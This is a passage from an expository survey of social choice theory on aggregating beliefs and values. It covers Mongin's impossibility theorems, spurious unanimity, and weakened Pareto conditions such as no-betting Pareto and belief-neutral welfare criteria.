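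Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, considered procedures that combine any set of beliefs and utilities a group might have. They assumed that the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on its members' values. They also assumed that the group adopts any belief its members all share, and that the procedure guarantees Pareto optimality. Only dictatorial procedures for combining beliefs meet these conditions.

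The first example shows how separating beliefs from values contributes to this. Suppose a procedure combines 0.8 and 0.2 into p = 0.7. To prefer a to b, the aggregator must then rank c above c′, as candidate 1 does. If the candidates exchange utility functions but keep their beliefs, both prefer b. The procedure still gives p = 0.7, so to prefer b the aggregator must now rank c′ above c. In both cases, setting p closer to candidate 1's belief commits the aggregator to candidate 1's ranking of c and c′.

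Later theorems dropped the assumption of separate aggregation and took the candidates as fixed. In 1989, Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish considered two agents who differ in both beliefs and utilities but rank at least one pair of prizes the same way. They proved that the only probability–utility pairs that agree with all the strict preferences the two agents share are the agents' own two pairs. The theorem does not cover the example with just c and c′, because the candidates rank the only two prizes in opposite orders.

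Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, extended the analysis to any finite number of candidates in Savage's framework, which has no ready-made lotteries. His later version in the Anscombe–Aumann setting has parallel results, which depend on how the candidates differ:

| Assumption about two or more candidates | Under Pareto indifference or weak Pareto | Under strong Pareto |
|---|---|---|
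| Probability functions are linearly independent | The aggregator has one candidate's utility function | Impossible unless all the utility functions match, up to scale and sign |
| Utility functions are affinely independent | The aggregator has one candidate's probability function | Impossible unless all the probability functions match |
| Both | The aggregator has one candidate's probability and utility functions | Impossible |

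Probability functions are linearly independent if none is a weighted sum of the others, where the weights may be negative. Mongin calls a candidate a "probability dictator" if the aggregator must adopt its probability function, a "utility dictator" if the aggregator must adopt its utility function, and an "overall dictator" if the aggregator must adopt both. Under Pareto indifference alone, the aggregator may instead reverse the dictator's utilities, because the weight on them can then be negative.

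We have derived the second row. To derive the first, we take any outcome x for which u(x) is not zero and divide the state-by-state equation by u(x). This expresses P as a weighted sum of the candidates' probability functions, where Pᵢ has coefficient wᵢuᵢ(x)/u(x). If the probability functions are linearly independent, only one set of coefficients can produce P, so each coefficient must be the same for every x. Any candidate with a non-zero weight therefore has the aggregator's utility function, up to scale and sign.

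Strong Pareto rules out even a dictator. An aggregator that copies candidate 1 is indifferent whenever candidate 1 is, but candidate 2 strictly ranks some of those acts, and strong Pareto would require the aggregator to follow that ranking. In terms of weights, strong Pareto makes every wᵢ positive, so all the candidates would have to share the aggregator's beliefs.

With two candidates, the assumptions are mild. They hold whenever the candidates' probabilities differ and neither utility function is a rescaled or reversed copy of the other. With three or more, independence is a stronger requirement, and Mongin notes that acceptable compromises can exist without it.

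We can construct one by adding two candidates to the original pair, so that each of the two probability functions occurs with each of the two utility functions. We give the probability functions weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and the utility functions weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and weight each candidate by the product of its two weights. The weighted sum of the four expected utilities then equals the expected utility under the averaged beliefs and averaged utilities. The aggregator has p = 0.62 and w = 0.4, so its beliefs are closer to candidate 1's and its utilities are closer to candidate 2's. It prefers b to a, but this no longer violates any Pareto condition, because the two new candidates also prefer b.

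This arrangement suits an agent whose candidates are hypotheses, if it treats questions of fact and questions of value as independent, because it would then give some weight to every combination of beliefs and values. A group of people may not include anyone who holds the missing combinations, and an aggregator that serves Alice and Bob can't add two fictional people whose preferences would break their agreement.

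Baccelli and Pivato (2020), in *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)*, call Mongin's 1995 theorem his most celebrated result on this topic and say it casts doubt on the way economists use ex ante Pareto conditions to evaluate institutions such as financial markets. The theorem doesn't settle whether an aggregator ought to respect agreement between parties with conflicting beliefs.

### Utilities that depend on the state

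The equation for a single state suggests that an aggregator can combine candidates with different beliefs if its utility for an outcome may vary with the state. It can then use the weighted sum of the candidates' expected utilities. Mongin shows that with any positive weights, this aggregator satisfies every version of the Pareto condition, however much the candidates disagree.

State-dependent utilities are often reasonable. The standard case is insurance, where money may be worth more or less to someone depending on whether they live or die. But in the first example, neither candidate's liking for c depends on whether E occurs. The aggregator's does, but only because candidate 1 has more influence when E occurs and candidate 2 has more when it doesn't.

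Another drawback is that the aggregator's preferences no longer determine its beliefs. With equal weights, it scores c and c′ at 0.8 and 0.2 in E, and at 0.2 and 0.8 outside it. Each score is the product of a probability and a utility, and we can factor the scores in many ways. The aggregator might give E a probability of 0.5, with utilities of 1.6 and 0.4 in E and 0.4 and 1.6 outside it, or a probability of 0.8, with utilities of 1 and 0.25 in E and 1 and 4 outside it. Both descriptions fit all its choices. For Mongin, an agent without definite probabilities is not really Bayesian, so this solution abandons the Bayesianism it was meant to preserve.

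In 1983, Karni, Schmeidler and Vind proposed a way to recover the probabilities. An agent reports its actual preferences and also how it would rank acts if its probabilities were some given function q. Since we know q, we can work out the agent's utilities in each state from the hypothetical ranking, then use those utilities and the actual ranking to find its real probabilities. Mongin doubts that an agent can always make sense of preferences based on probabilities it doesn't hold, but he thinks the alternatives have problems at least as serious.

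When he applies Pareto indifference to both rankings, with the same q for everyone, part of the impossibility returns. Let aᵢ be candidate i's weight in the actual ranking and bᵢ its weight in the hypothetical one. In any state where the candidates' utility functions are affinely independent,

bᵢP(s) = aᵢPᵢ(s) for every candidate i.

The aggregator must therefore take its relative probabilities across a set of such states from one candidate. Under strong Pareto and minimum agreement, all the candidates must agree on those relative probabilities.

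The result is weaker than the original because it covers only the states where the assumption holds. Mongin imagines two vacationers. In good weather, one prefers rock climbing to canoeing and doesn't care whether they picnic or swim, while the other cares only whether they picnic or swim. In bad weather, neither cares which of the four they do. The assumption therefore holds in good weather but fails in bad weather. The aggregator has to adopt one vacationer's view of how likely different kinds of good weather are relative to each other, such as excellent and fair, but doesn't have to do so for different kinds of bad weather.

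Mongin also gives an example in which each of three candidates rules out a different one of three states. The aggregator regards all three states as equally likely and does not copy any candidate's utilities, yet it satisfies Pareto indifference for both rankings. It can do so because the candidates' utility functions are dependent in every state. For only two Bayesian agents, however, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1991), in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, found that a Bayesian compromise respecting their shared preferences exists only under very restrictive conditions, even when utilities depend on the state and can be identified.

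### Beyond expected utility

Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, shows that replacing expected utility with a more permissive theory of choice doesn't help. This matters because many agents don't have precise probabilities. Zuber requires each agent's ranking of acts to be complete, transitive and continuous, and requires independence only for lotteries with known probabilities. He also assumes monotonicity: if one act's result is at least as good as another's in every state, the act is at least as good overall, and it is better if its result is better in some state.

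These conditions allow many ways of dealing with uncertainty. For example, an agent may have a set of probability functions and judge each act by its lowest expected utility across the set, a rule that Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed in 1989. Zuber also assumes independent prospects, as Harsanyi's proof did. He proves that an aggregator meeting these conditions can satisfy strong Pareto only if the candidates all maximize subjective expected utility and have the same probabilities. The aggregator then ranks acts by a weighted sum of the candidates' utilities.

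We can explain the proof with a grid that has a row for each candidate and a column for each state. Each cell contains the candidate's utility for an act's result in that state. We can evaluate the act by combining each row into that candidate's overall value and then combining those values, as the Pareto condition requires. We can also combine each column into a social utility for that state and then combine across states, as monotonicity requires. The two procedures must rank all possible grids the same way. Harsanyi's theorem for lotteries implies that the social utility in each state is a weighted sum of the candidates' utilities. Zuber shows that each candidate's overall value must then be a weighted sum across states, with the same weights for every candidate, and these weights are the probabilities the candidates share.

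The theorem rules out aggregation even when candidates have the same beliefs, if those beliefs are imprecise. Suppose both candidates believe only that the probability of E lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and judge acts by their lowest expected utility. Act a gives one candidate a utility of 1 if E occurs and the other a utility of 1 if it does not, and gives each 0 otherwise. Each candidate therefore values a at 0.3 and prefers a certain outcome worth 0.4 to each of them. An aggregator that adds their utilities with equal weights scores the certain outcome at 0.8. It scores a at 1 whether or not E occurs, so uncertainty about E has no effect on the sum. By monotonicity, the aggregator must prefer a, even though both candidates prefer the certain outcome.

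Zuber notes that state-dependent utilities help when expected-utility candidates have different beliefs, but don't restore aggregation for candidates like these. Giving up monotonicity might restore it. Some defenders of ex ante fairness have in effect proposed this, but their rules can lead an agent to abandon its own plans. For candidates that maximize expected utility, *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler 2004) instead applies the Pareto condition only where the candidates' beliefs coincide. That restriction would not help the two candidates above, because their beliefs about E are already identical.

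## Agreement for opposite reasons

An aggregator can escape the impossibility theorems if it stops maximizing subjective expected utility or stops following the candidates every time they agree. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's restriction takes the second approach, but the theorems alone don't explain why people with conflicting beliefs should get less deference when they agree. Mongin offered an explanation in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, which he wrote for a 1997 conference. The paper had begun to influence other work on the subject long before *Economics and Philosophy* published it in 2016.

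### Preferences and the reasons behind them

Mongin thinks the Pareto conditions get much of their appeal from other principles. One is that a state should carry out what its citizens unanimously decide. But deciding is not the same as preferring, since strategic voters can unanimously elect a candidate whom some of them rank last. Another is that it is good to make everyone better off. But people can prefer what is bad for them, like a smoker who would rather not quit. A person's taste for reading over gymnastics also doesn't show that libraries deserve more money, and Mongin doesn't see why it would if everyone shared that taste.

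He therefore asks what could oblige an observer, who is in the position of our aggregator, to follow a unanimous preference. His answer starts from three premises:

- The observer must have reasons for ranking the unanimously preferred option above the other.
- People's preferences between the two options are not, in themselves, such reasons.
- The observer may draw its reasons only from people's preferences and from their reasons for having them.

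The third premise bars the observer from bringing in values of its own. Because preferences are not reasons, by the second premise, the observer has only people's reasons to work with. If those reasons conflict, it needs a principle for deciding between them, which the third premise rules out. Mongin concludes that the observer is obliged neither to follow the shared preference nor to reverse it. He calls such agreement spurious unanimity. The term does not imply that anyone is irrational, because each person may have good reasons that conflict with other people's.

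Most of the dispute is about the second premise. Anyone who thinks satisfying people's preferences is good in itself, whatever the reasons for those preferences, will reject this premise, so the argument will not persuade them.

Mongin's main example is a bridge. A poor country, L, has old crafts, farming that does little harm to the environment, and a peaceful way of life. Its neighbor across the river, T, has grown rich quickly at the expense of its own traditions and environment. An international organization will pay for a bridge between them as soon as the people of L agree. One group in L expects a flood of products, people and techniques from T, and hopes it will sweep away what the group sees as a backward way of life. The other group thinks L is too small to interest T's businessmen, so it expects a little more convenience and no threat to the traditions it loves. Everyone in L wants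 the bridge, but Mongin argues that the organization shouldn't use their agreement as a reason to fund it.

Suppose that, compared with having no bridge, the first group values a flood at 10 and a trickle at 1, while the second values them at −10 and 1. If the first group gives the flood a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.05, the bridge is worth 9.1 to the first group and 0.45 to the second. An observer who thinks the two outcomes equally likely would calculate that the bridge is worth 5.5 to the first group and −4.5 to the second, and would therefore conclude that it harms half the people who are asking for it.

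But an observer who puts the chance of a flood below one in eleven would conclude that both groups gain. The first group would be right that it gains but wrong about how much. Under Mongin's definition, the agreement is spurious in either case. Some later restrictions on the Pareto condition depend instead on whether the agreement could survive if everyone held the same belief. It could not in an example from Marc Fleurbaey's obituary of Mongin, where two sides agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

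### How common the problem is

The shared preference for act a over act b in the previous section was spuriously unanimous. Mongin shows that in Savage's theory, any two candidates that have different beliefs and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders will spuriously agree about infinitely many bets.

This count depends on what we accept as a reason. In Savage's theory, only an agent's probabilities and utilities can justify its preferences, so Mongin looks for conflicts in those. He suspects that other theories of choice have the same problem if they treat beliefs and desires as independent reasons for acting and allow every combination of them, but he doesn't try to prove it.

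People can also refuse to make the same judgment for conflicting reasons. Kurata and Nakamura say in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) that spurious unanimity can arise even among people with the same set of probability functions. Suppose two people both think the probability of E could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, and they compare the same two acts. Act a yields c if E occurs and c′ otherwise, and act b does the reverse. Neither person will affirm that b is at least as good as a. The first prefers c and refuses because E might be likely, while the second prefers c′ and refuses because E might be unlikely.

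### Why the observer need not be Bayesian

Most writers who discuss the impossibility theorem keep the requirement that the aggregator satisfy Savage's axioms and drop the Pareto condition, so their case against the Pareto condition is only as strong as their case for the axioms. Mongin points out that even if individuals ought to obey these axioms, we need a further argument to show that an observer who judges on their behalf should too. Defenders of Diamond's coin toss would say that the observer shouldn't obey them.

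Mongin's own argument avoids this question because it assumes only that the observer needs reasons and must take them from the people concerned. It therefore applies even to the aggregator that escapes the theorem by adding up the candidates' expected utilities and letting its utilities vary with the state. That aggregator follows every unanimous preference, including the one for the bridge. Mongin grants that his argument is less sharp than a theorem, and some readers may prefer to use it as extra support for dropping the Pareto condition.

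### A restricted principle and the urn

The obvious remedy is to apply the Pareto condition only when people's reasons agree. Mongin considers a principle that requires the observer to follow a unanimous preference if and only if people agree on both the probability rankings and the utility rankings behind it. This also removes the impossibility, because the proof must apply the Pareto condition to at least one genuine agreement and at least one spurious one. Without the spurious cases, some aggregators satisfy the principle without copying anyone.

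Mongin nevertheless rejects the restricted principle because of an example. An urn contains black and white balls, of which, say, 1 in 100 is white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer who sees neither ball then asks each of them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even (0 or 2).

Someone who has drawn a white ball knows that the number is even only if the other person also drew white, and so answers 0.01. Someone who has drawn a black ball answers 0.99. If both answer 0.01, they agree that an even number is very unlikely. But the observer can infer from their answers that both drew white, so it should be certain that the number is 2, which is even.

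The example also counts against averaging people's probabilities, a method statisticians call linear pooling. With equal weights, the results are as follows:

| Balls drawn | The two answers | Average | What the observer can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both black | 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.99 | Certainly even |
| One white, one black | 0.01 and 0.99 | 0.50 | Certainly odd |
| Both white | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.01 | Certainly even |

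Changing the weights doesn't help in the last row, because every weighted average of 0.01 and 0.01 is 0.01. Any other rule that adopts a probability everyone agrees on gives the same wrong result.

Mongin uses this against the restricted principle by showing that the principle commits a Bayesian observer to following people's shared probability judgments. If everyone prefers outcome c to c′, we can compare a bet that pays c if the number is odd and c′ otherwise with a bet that pays c if the number is even and c′ otherwise. After drawing white balls, both people prefer to bet on odd. They agree about the probabilities and the prizes, so the restricted principle requires the observer to prefer that bet too. An observer that maximizes expected utility will prefer betting on odd only if it thinks odd is more likely than even, which is the wrong conclusion.

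This objection applies to fewer cases than the argument from conflicting reasons. It requires that people have private information, that the observer learn about it only through their answers, and that they not hear each other's answers. If they heard each other's answers, each would realize that the other had drawn a white ball, and both would become certain that the number was even. The observer could then safely agree with them. Mongin conjectures that no fixed number of such exchanges is enough in every case. But Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people who start with the same probabilities and have common knowledge of each other's updated probabilities must end up with equal ones. The urn example therefore doesn't count against the restricted principle when exchanging more answers would not change the candidates' probabilities.

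A different problem remains in that case. *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (Nehring 2005) describes two business partners who know each other's opinions and still disagree. They are considering an investment that returns ten times its cost if two independent conditions both hold, and nothing otherwise, so it is worth making if the chance of success is above 10%. One partner gives the conditions probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other gives them 10% and 90%. Both put the chance of success at 9% and want to decline. But averaging their probabilities for each condition gives 50% and 50%, which makes the chance of success 25%.

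The partners share the same utilities and the same estimate of success, but they have opposite reasons for that estimate. So agreement on a probability can itself be spurious. We could average their estimates of success directly and keep the 9%, but the resulting probability function would give the second condition a probability of 50% overall and only 18% if the first condition holds (0.09/0.5), even though both partners consider the conditions independent.

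### The bridge without uncertainty

Some economists reject the Pareto condition for uncertain prospects when people's probabilities differ, but keep it for sure outcomes. Mongin calls them the ex post school. He credits Broome and others with an objection he thinks is serious: no outcome is really final, because each has uncertain consequences of its own. His own objection is that people can agree for opposite reasons even when nothing is uncertain.

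In his second version of the bridge example, everyone knows that the bridge will destroy L's traditional way of life and make life more convenient for the poor. A group Mongin calls the cynics would like to see the old ways go, but regrets the convenience, because better-off poor people will demand more political influence. The sentimentalists want the convenience and regret the loss of the old ways. Each group thinks its gain outweighs its loss. In numbers of our own:

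| | End of the old ways | More convenience | Bridge as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cynics | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Sentimentalists | −1 | 3 | 2 |

Mongin argues that the observer can't endorse both sets of reasons. It has to decide for itself whether each consequence is good or bad, and if it supports the bridge, it does so because it has sided with one of the groups.

This seems to go too far, because many good compromises have the same structure. Two parties may support a budget because each gets a program it wants in return for one it dislikes, and it would be strange to tell them that their agreement counts for nothing. The observer also may not have to take sides. If it gives the cynics a weight of a₁ and the sentimentalists a weight of a₂, the bridge scores 2a₁ + 2a₂, which is positive for any positive weights, so the observer can support the bridge without choosing particular weights. By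 contrast, the weights can matter when there is disagreement about facts. In the previous section, the verdict on two acts depended on whether the aggregator gave more weight to the same candidate on facts and on values.

An observer could still oppose the bridge by giving the groups different weights on different questions. It might do this if it thought each group had better judgment on one of the questions. If it sides entirely with the sentimentalists about the old ways and with the cynics about convenience, the bridge scores −2. Sher (2020), in *How perspective-based aggregation undermines the Pareto principle*, argues more generally that when people form preferences by combining several criteria, an observer who considers those criteria directly will naturally violate the Pareto principle.

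Nehring gives a legal example of this. Three judges may award damages only if the defendant had a duty of care, was negligent and caused the harm. Each judge rejects a different one of these claims, so all three would deny damages. But two judges support each claim, so a panel that votes on the claims separately has to award damages. Requiring more than a two-thirds majority on each claim would prevent this. Nehring proves that no such adjustment is enough when a conclusion depends on at least five premises, none of them necessary or sufficient on its own. In that case, every non-dictatorial rule that settles the premises separately can overturn a unanimous conclusion.

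Ordinary trade is less vulnerable than public compromise. *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2013) compares two trades with the same arithmetic. In the first, Alice and Bob each have an apple and a banana. Alice values an apple at 2 and a banana at 1, and Bob values them the other way round. If Alice trades her banana for Bob's apple, each goes from 3 to 4. In the second, Ann and Bill each have an asset that will pay $1 whatever the stock market does. Ann thinks the probability of a large rise in the market is 2/3, and Bill thinks it is 1/3. If Ann takes both dollars after a large rise and Bill takes both otherwise, each expects $4/3 instead of $1.

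Gayer and colleagues see nothing wrong with the fruit trade, since there is no point in arguing about tastes. Ann and Bill, however, can't both be right. Similarly, someone might buy a ring for $100 because they find it beautiful or because they believe it can foretell the future. Only the second reason implies that the buyer or the seller is mistaken.

Mongin's argument need not count against the fruit trade either. Alice agrees to it because she gets an apple and Bob because he gets a banana, but neither objects to what the other gets. The cynics and sentimentalists, by contrast, assign opposite values to the same public consequences. So differing reasons are harmless when each person cares only about their own share, and the hard cases are compromises about consequences shared by everyone.

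### Consent and the right to be wrong

Some economists would let Ann and Bill make their bet. In *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, Duffie (2014) imagines two investors who know they are trading only because their beliefs differ, and whose trade harms no one else. He finds the Pareto criterion more persuasive than any principle that would stop them, and calls this the "consenting-adults criterion". He also asks why a regulator should treat differences in belief differently from differences in taste, when no one can tell from the trades which is which. Ann's choices would look the same if she thought a large rise was as likely as not and valued a dollar at 4/3 after a large rise and 2/3 otherwise. Her bet with Bill would then resemble the exchange of fruit.

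This is a serious problem for a regulator who sees only trades. It matters less for Mongin, whose observer knows people's reasons as well as their choices. The buyer of the magic ring can tell us what he believes it does.

Crès and Tvede (2018), in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*, defend the bet with a different argument. They propose three conditions for a regulator. It should allow any mutually beneficial trade among people with the same beliefs. If it allows several such trades separately, it should allow them together. If it allows two unrelated trades together, it should allow each one alone. They prove that only a regulator that permits every mutually beneficial trade meets all three conditions.

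Their proof adds two people to Ann and Bill's bet. Cai shares Ann's beliefs and will be poor if the market doesn't rise, while Djal shares Bill's beliefs and will be poor if it does. Ann can insure Cai by paying a dollar if the market doesn't rise and receiving a dollar if it does, and Bill can insure Djal by doing the opposite. The regulator should allow both trades, separately and together. But everyone would end up with the same amounts if Ann had traded with Bill and Cai with Djal. The third condition then lets us remove Cai and Djal, which leaves Ann and Bill's bet.

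Someone who objects to the bet can reject this last step. The combined trade was acceptable because Ann and Bill were taking on Cai and Djal's risks, and without Cai and Djal there is no risk left to insure.

A more radical defense denies that there is an observer who needs reasons. Boettke (2013) explains in *Peter Boettke's second comment on Brennan et al* that the economist James Buchanan treated agreement as the ultimate test of welfare. He saw a reformer's proposals as hypotheses, which fail if people don't agree on them. Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argue in *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, that if reaching decisions took no time or effort, a rational individual would always want political decisions to require everyone's consent. This position rests on the view, which Econlib's *Constitutional Democracy* attributes to Buchanan and Geoffrey Brennan, that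 individuals are the source of all value and nobody is entitled to define the good apart from individuals' preferences.

Sugden (2013), in *The behavioural economist and the social planner*, draws a similar conclusion about economic advice. He thinks economists should address people who are looking for mutually beneficial agreements, not a planner who maximizes overall well-being. They should tell these people that agreeing is "in the interests of each of you separately". An adviser could say this to both groups in L, as long as each group's own beliefs determine what is in its interests. But an adviser who expected the flood could hardly say it to the traditionalists in good conscience.

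Mongin can accept much of this, because he distinguishes what people decide from what they prefer. He thinks spurious agreement is probably a problem for democratic decisions too, but not one that calls democracy into question. The organization could therefore respect a vote for the bridge without judging the bridge to be better. An aggregator in Harsanyi's sense has to make that judgment, because it ranks options.

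Nehring distinguishes two further defenses. The pluralist defense is that rational people can disagree even when they have the same information, so their disagreement is no evidence that anyone has made a mistake. The liberal defense is that people have a right to make mistakes in their own affairs. He finds both persuasive for the two business partners, who are risking their own money. But if the two were trustees investing for an underage heir, they would have no right to make mistakes with the heir's money, and their preferences would matter only as evidence about what would be best for the heir.

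Nehring argues that the trustees may then settle on a 25% chance of success and invest, although each thinks the chance is 9%. He reasons that because the two conditions are independent, the trustees' opinions about the combination add nothing to their opinions about each condition. He admits that this looks paradoxical, because either trustee acting alone should decline, but replies that the group is an agent in its own right, with its own belief. The heir might still wonder why adding a second trustee who also opposes the investment should lead the group to invest.

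### When the candidates are hypotheses

The defenses that appeal to consent and autonomy don't apply to an agent whose candidate utility functions are hypotheses about what is valuable, because a hypothesis can't consent and has no right to make its own mistakes. The agent is more like a trustee trying to work out what is best from sources whose preferences don't count in themselves.

But this agent has a reason to respect unanimity that Mongin's observer lacks. Suppose the agent is certain that either the cynics' values or the sentimentalists' values are correct. The bridge scores 2 on both hypotheses, so the agent knows that the bridge is better even though it doesn't know why, and it doesn't need to decide between the conflicting reasons.

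This reasoning fails if no hypothesis in the set is correct. The sentimentalists might be right about the old ways and the cynics about convenience, in which case the bridge scores −2. Agreement for the same reasons is safer. If both hypotheses valued each consequence at 1, the bridge would still score 2 however we combined their views.

Hypotheses that include their own factual beliefs need more care. Both candidates in the previous section preferred act a, which has a 0.8 chance of producing the better outcome if one of them is right about everything. But the likelihood of E usually has nothing to do with whether c is better than c′, so the first candidate could be right about the facts and the second about the values. In that case, act b would have the 0.8 chance. An agent that takes this possibility seriously should use the previous section's four-candidate set, whose members disagree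 about the two acts.

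## Weaker unanimity conditions that permit averaging

In the event E example, both candidates rank act a above act b. Candidate 1 does so because it assigns E a high probability and ranks outcome c above c′, and candidate 2 because it assigns E a low probability and ranks c′ above c. An aggregator that averages their beliefs and their utilities may not rank a above b. Several economists have concluded that it doesn't have to, and have looked for a Pareto condition that doesn't apply to agreements like this one but still constrains the aggregator.

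### Acts with agreed probabilities

In 2004, Gilboa and colleagues proposed applying Pareto indifference only to acts whose outcomes depend on events to which every candidate gives the same probability. They call these acts lotteries because the candidates agree on the chance of each outcome. If every candidate is indifferent between two lotteries, the aggregator must be too.

Their motivating example is a duel that either of two gentlemen could call off. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. At exactly 85%, the duel is worth 0.85 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 to each of them, so both want to fight. An aggregator that gives each man's utility a weight of one half values the duel at −2 whichever man dies, so it prefers no duel whatever its beliefs about who will win. Gilboa and colleagues argue only that society can't justify the duel by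 the gentlemen's agreement, not that the duel shouldn't take place.

The restricted condition holds exactly when the aggregator's utility function is a weighted sum of the candidates' utility functions, up to a constant, and its probability function is a weighted sum of the candidates' probability functions. The probability weights add up to 1 and need not match the utility weights. As in Harsanyi's theorem, some weights may be negative unless we add further conditions.

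The utility result is Harsanyi's theorem applied to the agreed lotteries. The belief result is more surprising, because a condition about agreed events also constrains the aggregator's probabilities for disputed ones. The proof starts with an event that every candidate gives probability ½. Every candidate is indifferent between betting on it and betting against it, so the aggregator must be indifferent too, and therefore must give it ½.

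Now take two events A and B such that each candidate considers A exactly as likely as B, although the candidates may disagree about how likely that is. Because Savage's theory lets us divide events finely, we can find a "coin" that everyone, including the aggregator, considers fair and unrelated to A and B. Consider the event that either A occurs and the coin lands heads, or B does not occur and the coin lands tails. Candidate i gives it a probability of

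½Pᵢ(A) + ½[1 − Pᵢ(B)] = ½.

The aggregator must therefore also give it ½, which is possible only if the aggregator considers A and B equally likely too. So the aggregator's probability for any event depends only on the candidates' probabilities for that event. A similar argument with mixtures shows that this dependence is linear.

With non-negative weights, the aggregator's probability for E can be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. The restricted condition doesn't apply to a and b because the candidates disagree about E, so the aggregator may prefer either act or be indifferent. The aggregator that gave E a probability of 0.6 and candidate 1's utilities a weight of 0.4 preferred b although both candidates preferred a, so it violated the full Pareto condition, but it satisfies the restricted condition.

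Nascimento has extended the theorem to aggregators that only approximately respect unanimity. If the aggregator comes close to respecting the candidates' unanimous judgments about lotteries and about which events are more likely, its utilities and probabilities are close to weighted sums of theirs.

### One belief under which everyone gains

The 2004 condition doesn't apply to a trade between people who disagree about the odds, even if the trade would make sense without the disagreement. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) gives the example of Agnes, whose start-up will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose a $1 million investment if it fails. She thinks its chance of success is 0.9 but won't risk her own money. Barry, who runs a venture capital fund, thinks the chance is only 0.3 but is willing to put up the $1 million for half the profit. Both would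 still want this deal if Barry shared Agnes's optimism, so it doesn't depend on their disagreement.

One act no-betting-Pareto dominates another if everyone involved prefers it given their own beliefs, and there is also a single probability function under which all of them would prefer it, even if none of them holds that belief. A person is involved if, in at least one state, they prefer one act's outcome to the other's.

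Act a fails the second requirement. If both candidates assigned E probability p, candidate 1 would gain 2p − 1 from a over b, and candidate 2 would gain 1 − 2p. No value of p makes both gains positive. Act b fails the first requirement because neither candidate prefers it, so neither act dominates the other. This condition only removes some comparisons from the unanimity order, which was already incomplete. Unlike the 2004 condition, it doesn't produce an aggregator with averaged beliefs and utilities.

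A test for the second requirement does use weighted sums. Gilboa and colleagues prove that a suitable shared belief exists exactly when, for every way of weighting the people involved, the first act gives a higher weighted sum of utilities in at least one state. In our example, with equal weights, a and b give the same total utility in every state, so a fails the test.

The proof uses a game in which one player picks a state and the other picks a person. The first player receives that person's gain from the proposed switch in that state. If the players randomize, the first player's strategy is a probability function over states and the second player's is a set of weights on people. The minimax theorem implies that some probability function guarantees the first player a positive expected payoff exactly when, for every set of weights, some state gives a positive expected payoff.

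The test uses people's utilities but not their beliefs, which could make it practical for regulators. Gilboa and colleagues imagine requiring banks and pension funds to present a single belief under which no party to a large trade would lose.

Nobody has to hold the shared belief, and it can even contradict something all the parties agree on. Gilboa and colleagues defend this by pointing out that when beliefs conflict, someone must be wrong, and then everyone could be. But allowing such beliefs means we can make a bet acceptable by adding a state that everyone considers impossible. Suppose a yields an outcome worth 10 to both candidates in such a state, while b yields c′. If both candidates gave this state a probability of 0.5, both would prefer a, so a now dominates b even though nothing that either candidate considers possible has changed. Gilboa and colleagues recognize this problem and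 conclude that one must choose the set of states carefully.

Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the definition may also be too strict for people who don't have precise probabilities.

### Every belief between the candidates' own

In *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014) tell a story in which two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, bet $100 on whether a pillow had a natural filling. Joe thought the chance was 0.9, and Bob thought it was 0.1. They could find out only by cutting the pillow open, and they agreed that the winner would pay $50 to replace it. Each expected to gain $80 from the bet and spend $45 on the replacement, for a net profit of $35.

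No shared belief would make both men want this bet, so it doesn't no-betting-Pareto dominate leaving the pillow alone. But leaving the pillow alone doesn't dominate the bet either, because both men prefer to bet. The no-betting condition therefore doesn't rank the two, even though the bet is certain to waste $50.

Brunnermeier and colleagues can rank them because they don't require anyone to prefer the better option according to their own beliefs. They assume the planner knows that some of the beliefs are distorted, but not which ones. The planner therefore accepts only conclusions that hold under every weighted average of the parties' beliefs. One option is "belief-neutral superior" to another if, for a fixed set of utility weights, its weighted sum of expected utilities is at least as high under every such average and higher under at least one. The bet loses the two men $50 in total under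 every belief, so leaving the pillow alone is superior if a dollar counts equally for both.

A second version doesn't use utility weights. An option is belief-neutral inefficient if, under every belief in the range, some available alternative is better for at least one party and worse for none. The alternative can vary with the belief. Under Joe's belief, for example, the bet is worth $35 to him and costs Bob $85, so both would be better off if Bob gave Joe $80 and they kept the pillow.

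Under the first version, a's advantage over b is (2p − 1)(2w − 1), where w is the weight on candidate 1's utilities and p ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. If w is one half, the two acts always tie. Otherwise the advantage changes sign at p = 0.5, so neither act is superior.

Under the second version, acts a and b are both inefficient if we add outcome d, which is worth 0.6 to both candidates, and allow gambles between the outcomes. For example, if both candidates gave E a probability of 0.8, a would be worth 0.8 to candidate 1 and 0.2 to candidate 2, while an even gamble between c and d would be worth 0.8 and 0.3. We can find a similar improvement on a for every other p in the range, and on b as well. Option d is efficient, although each candidate, using its own probability for E, values a at 0.8 and so would choose it over d.

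Brunnermeier and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is paternalistic and often leaves options unranked. For example, suppose Bob had thought that the pillow was probably poisonous, and that removing it would produce a social benefit of $100 if it was. The bet would then produce a net gain under Bob's belief and a net loss under Joe's.

### The observer's own beliefs

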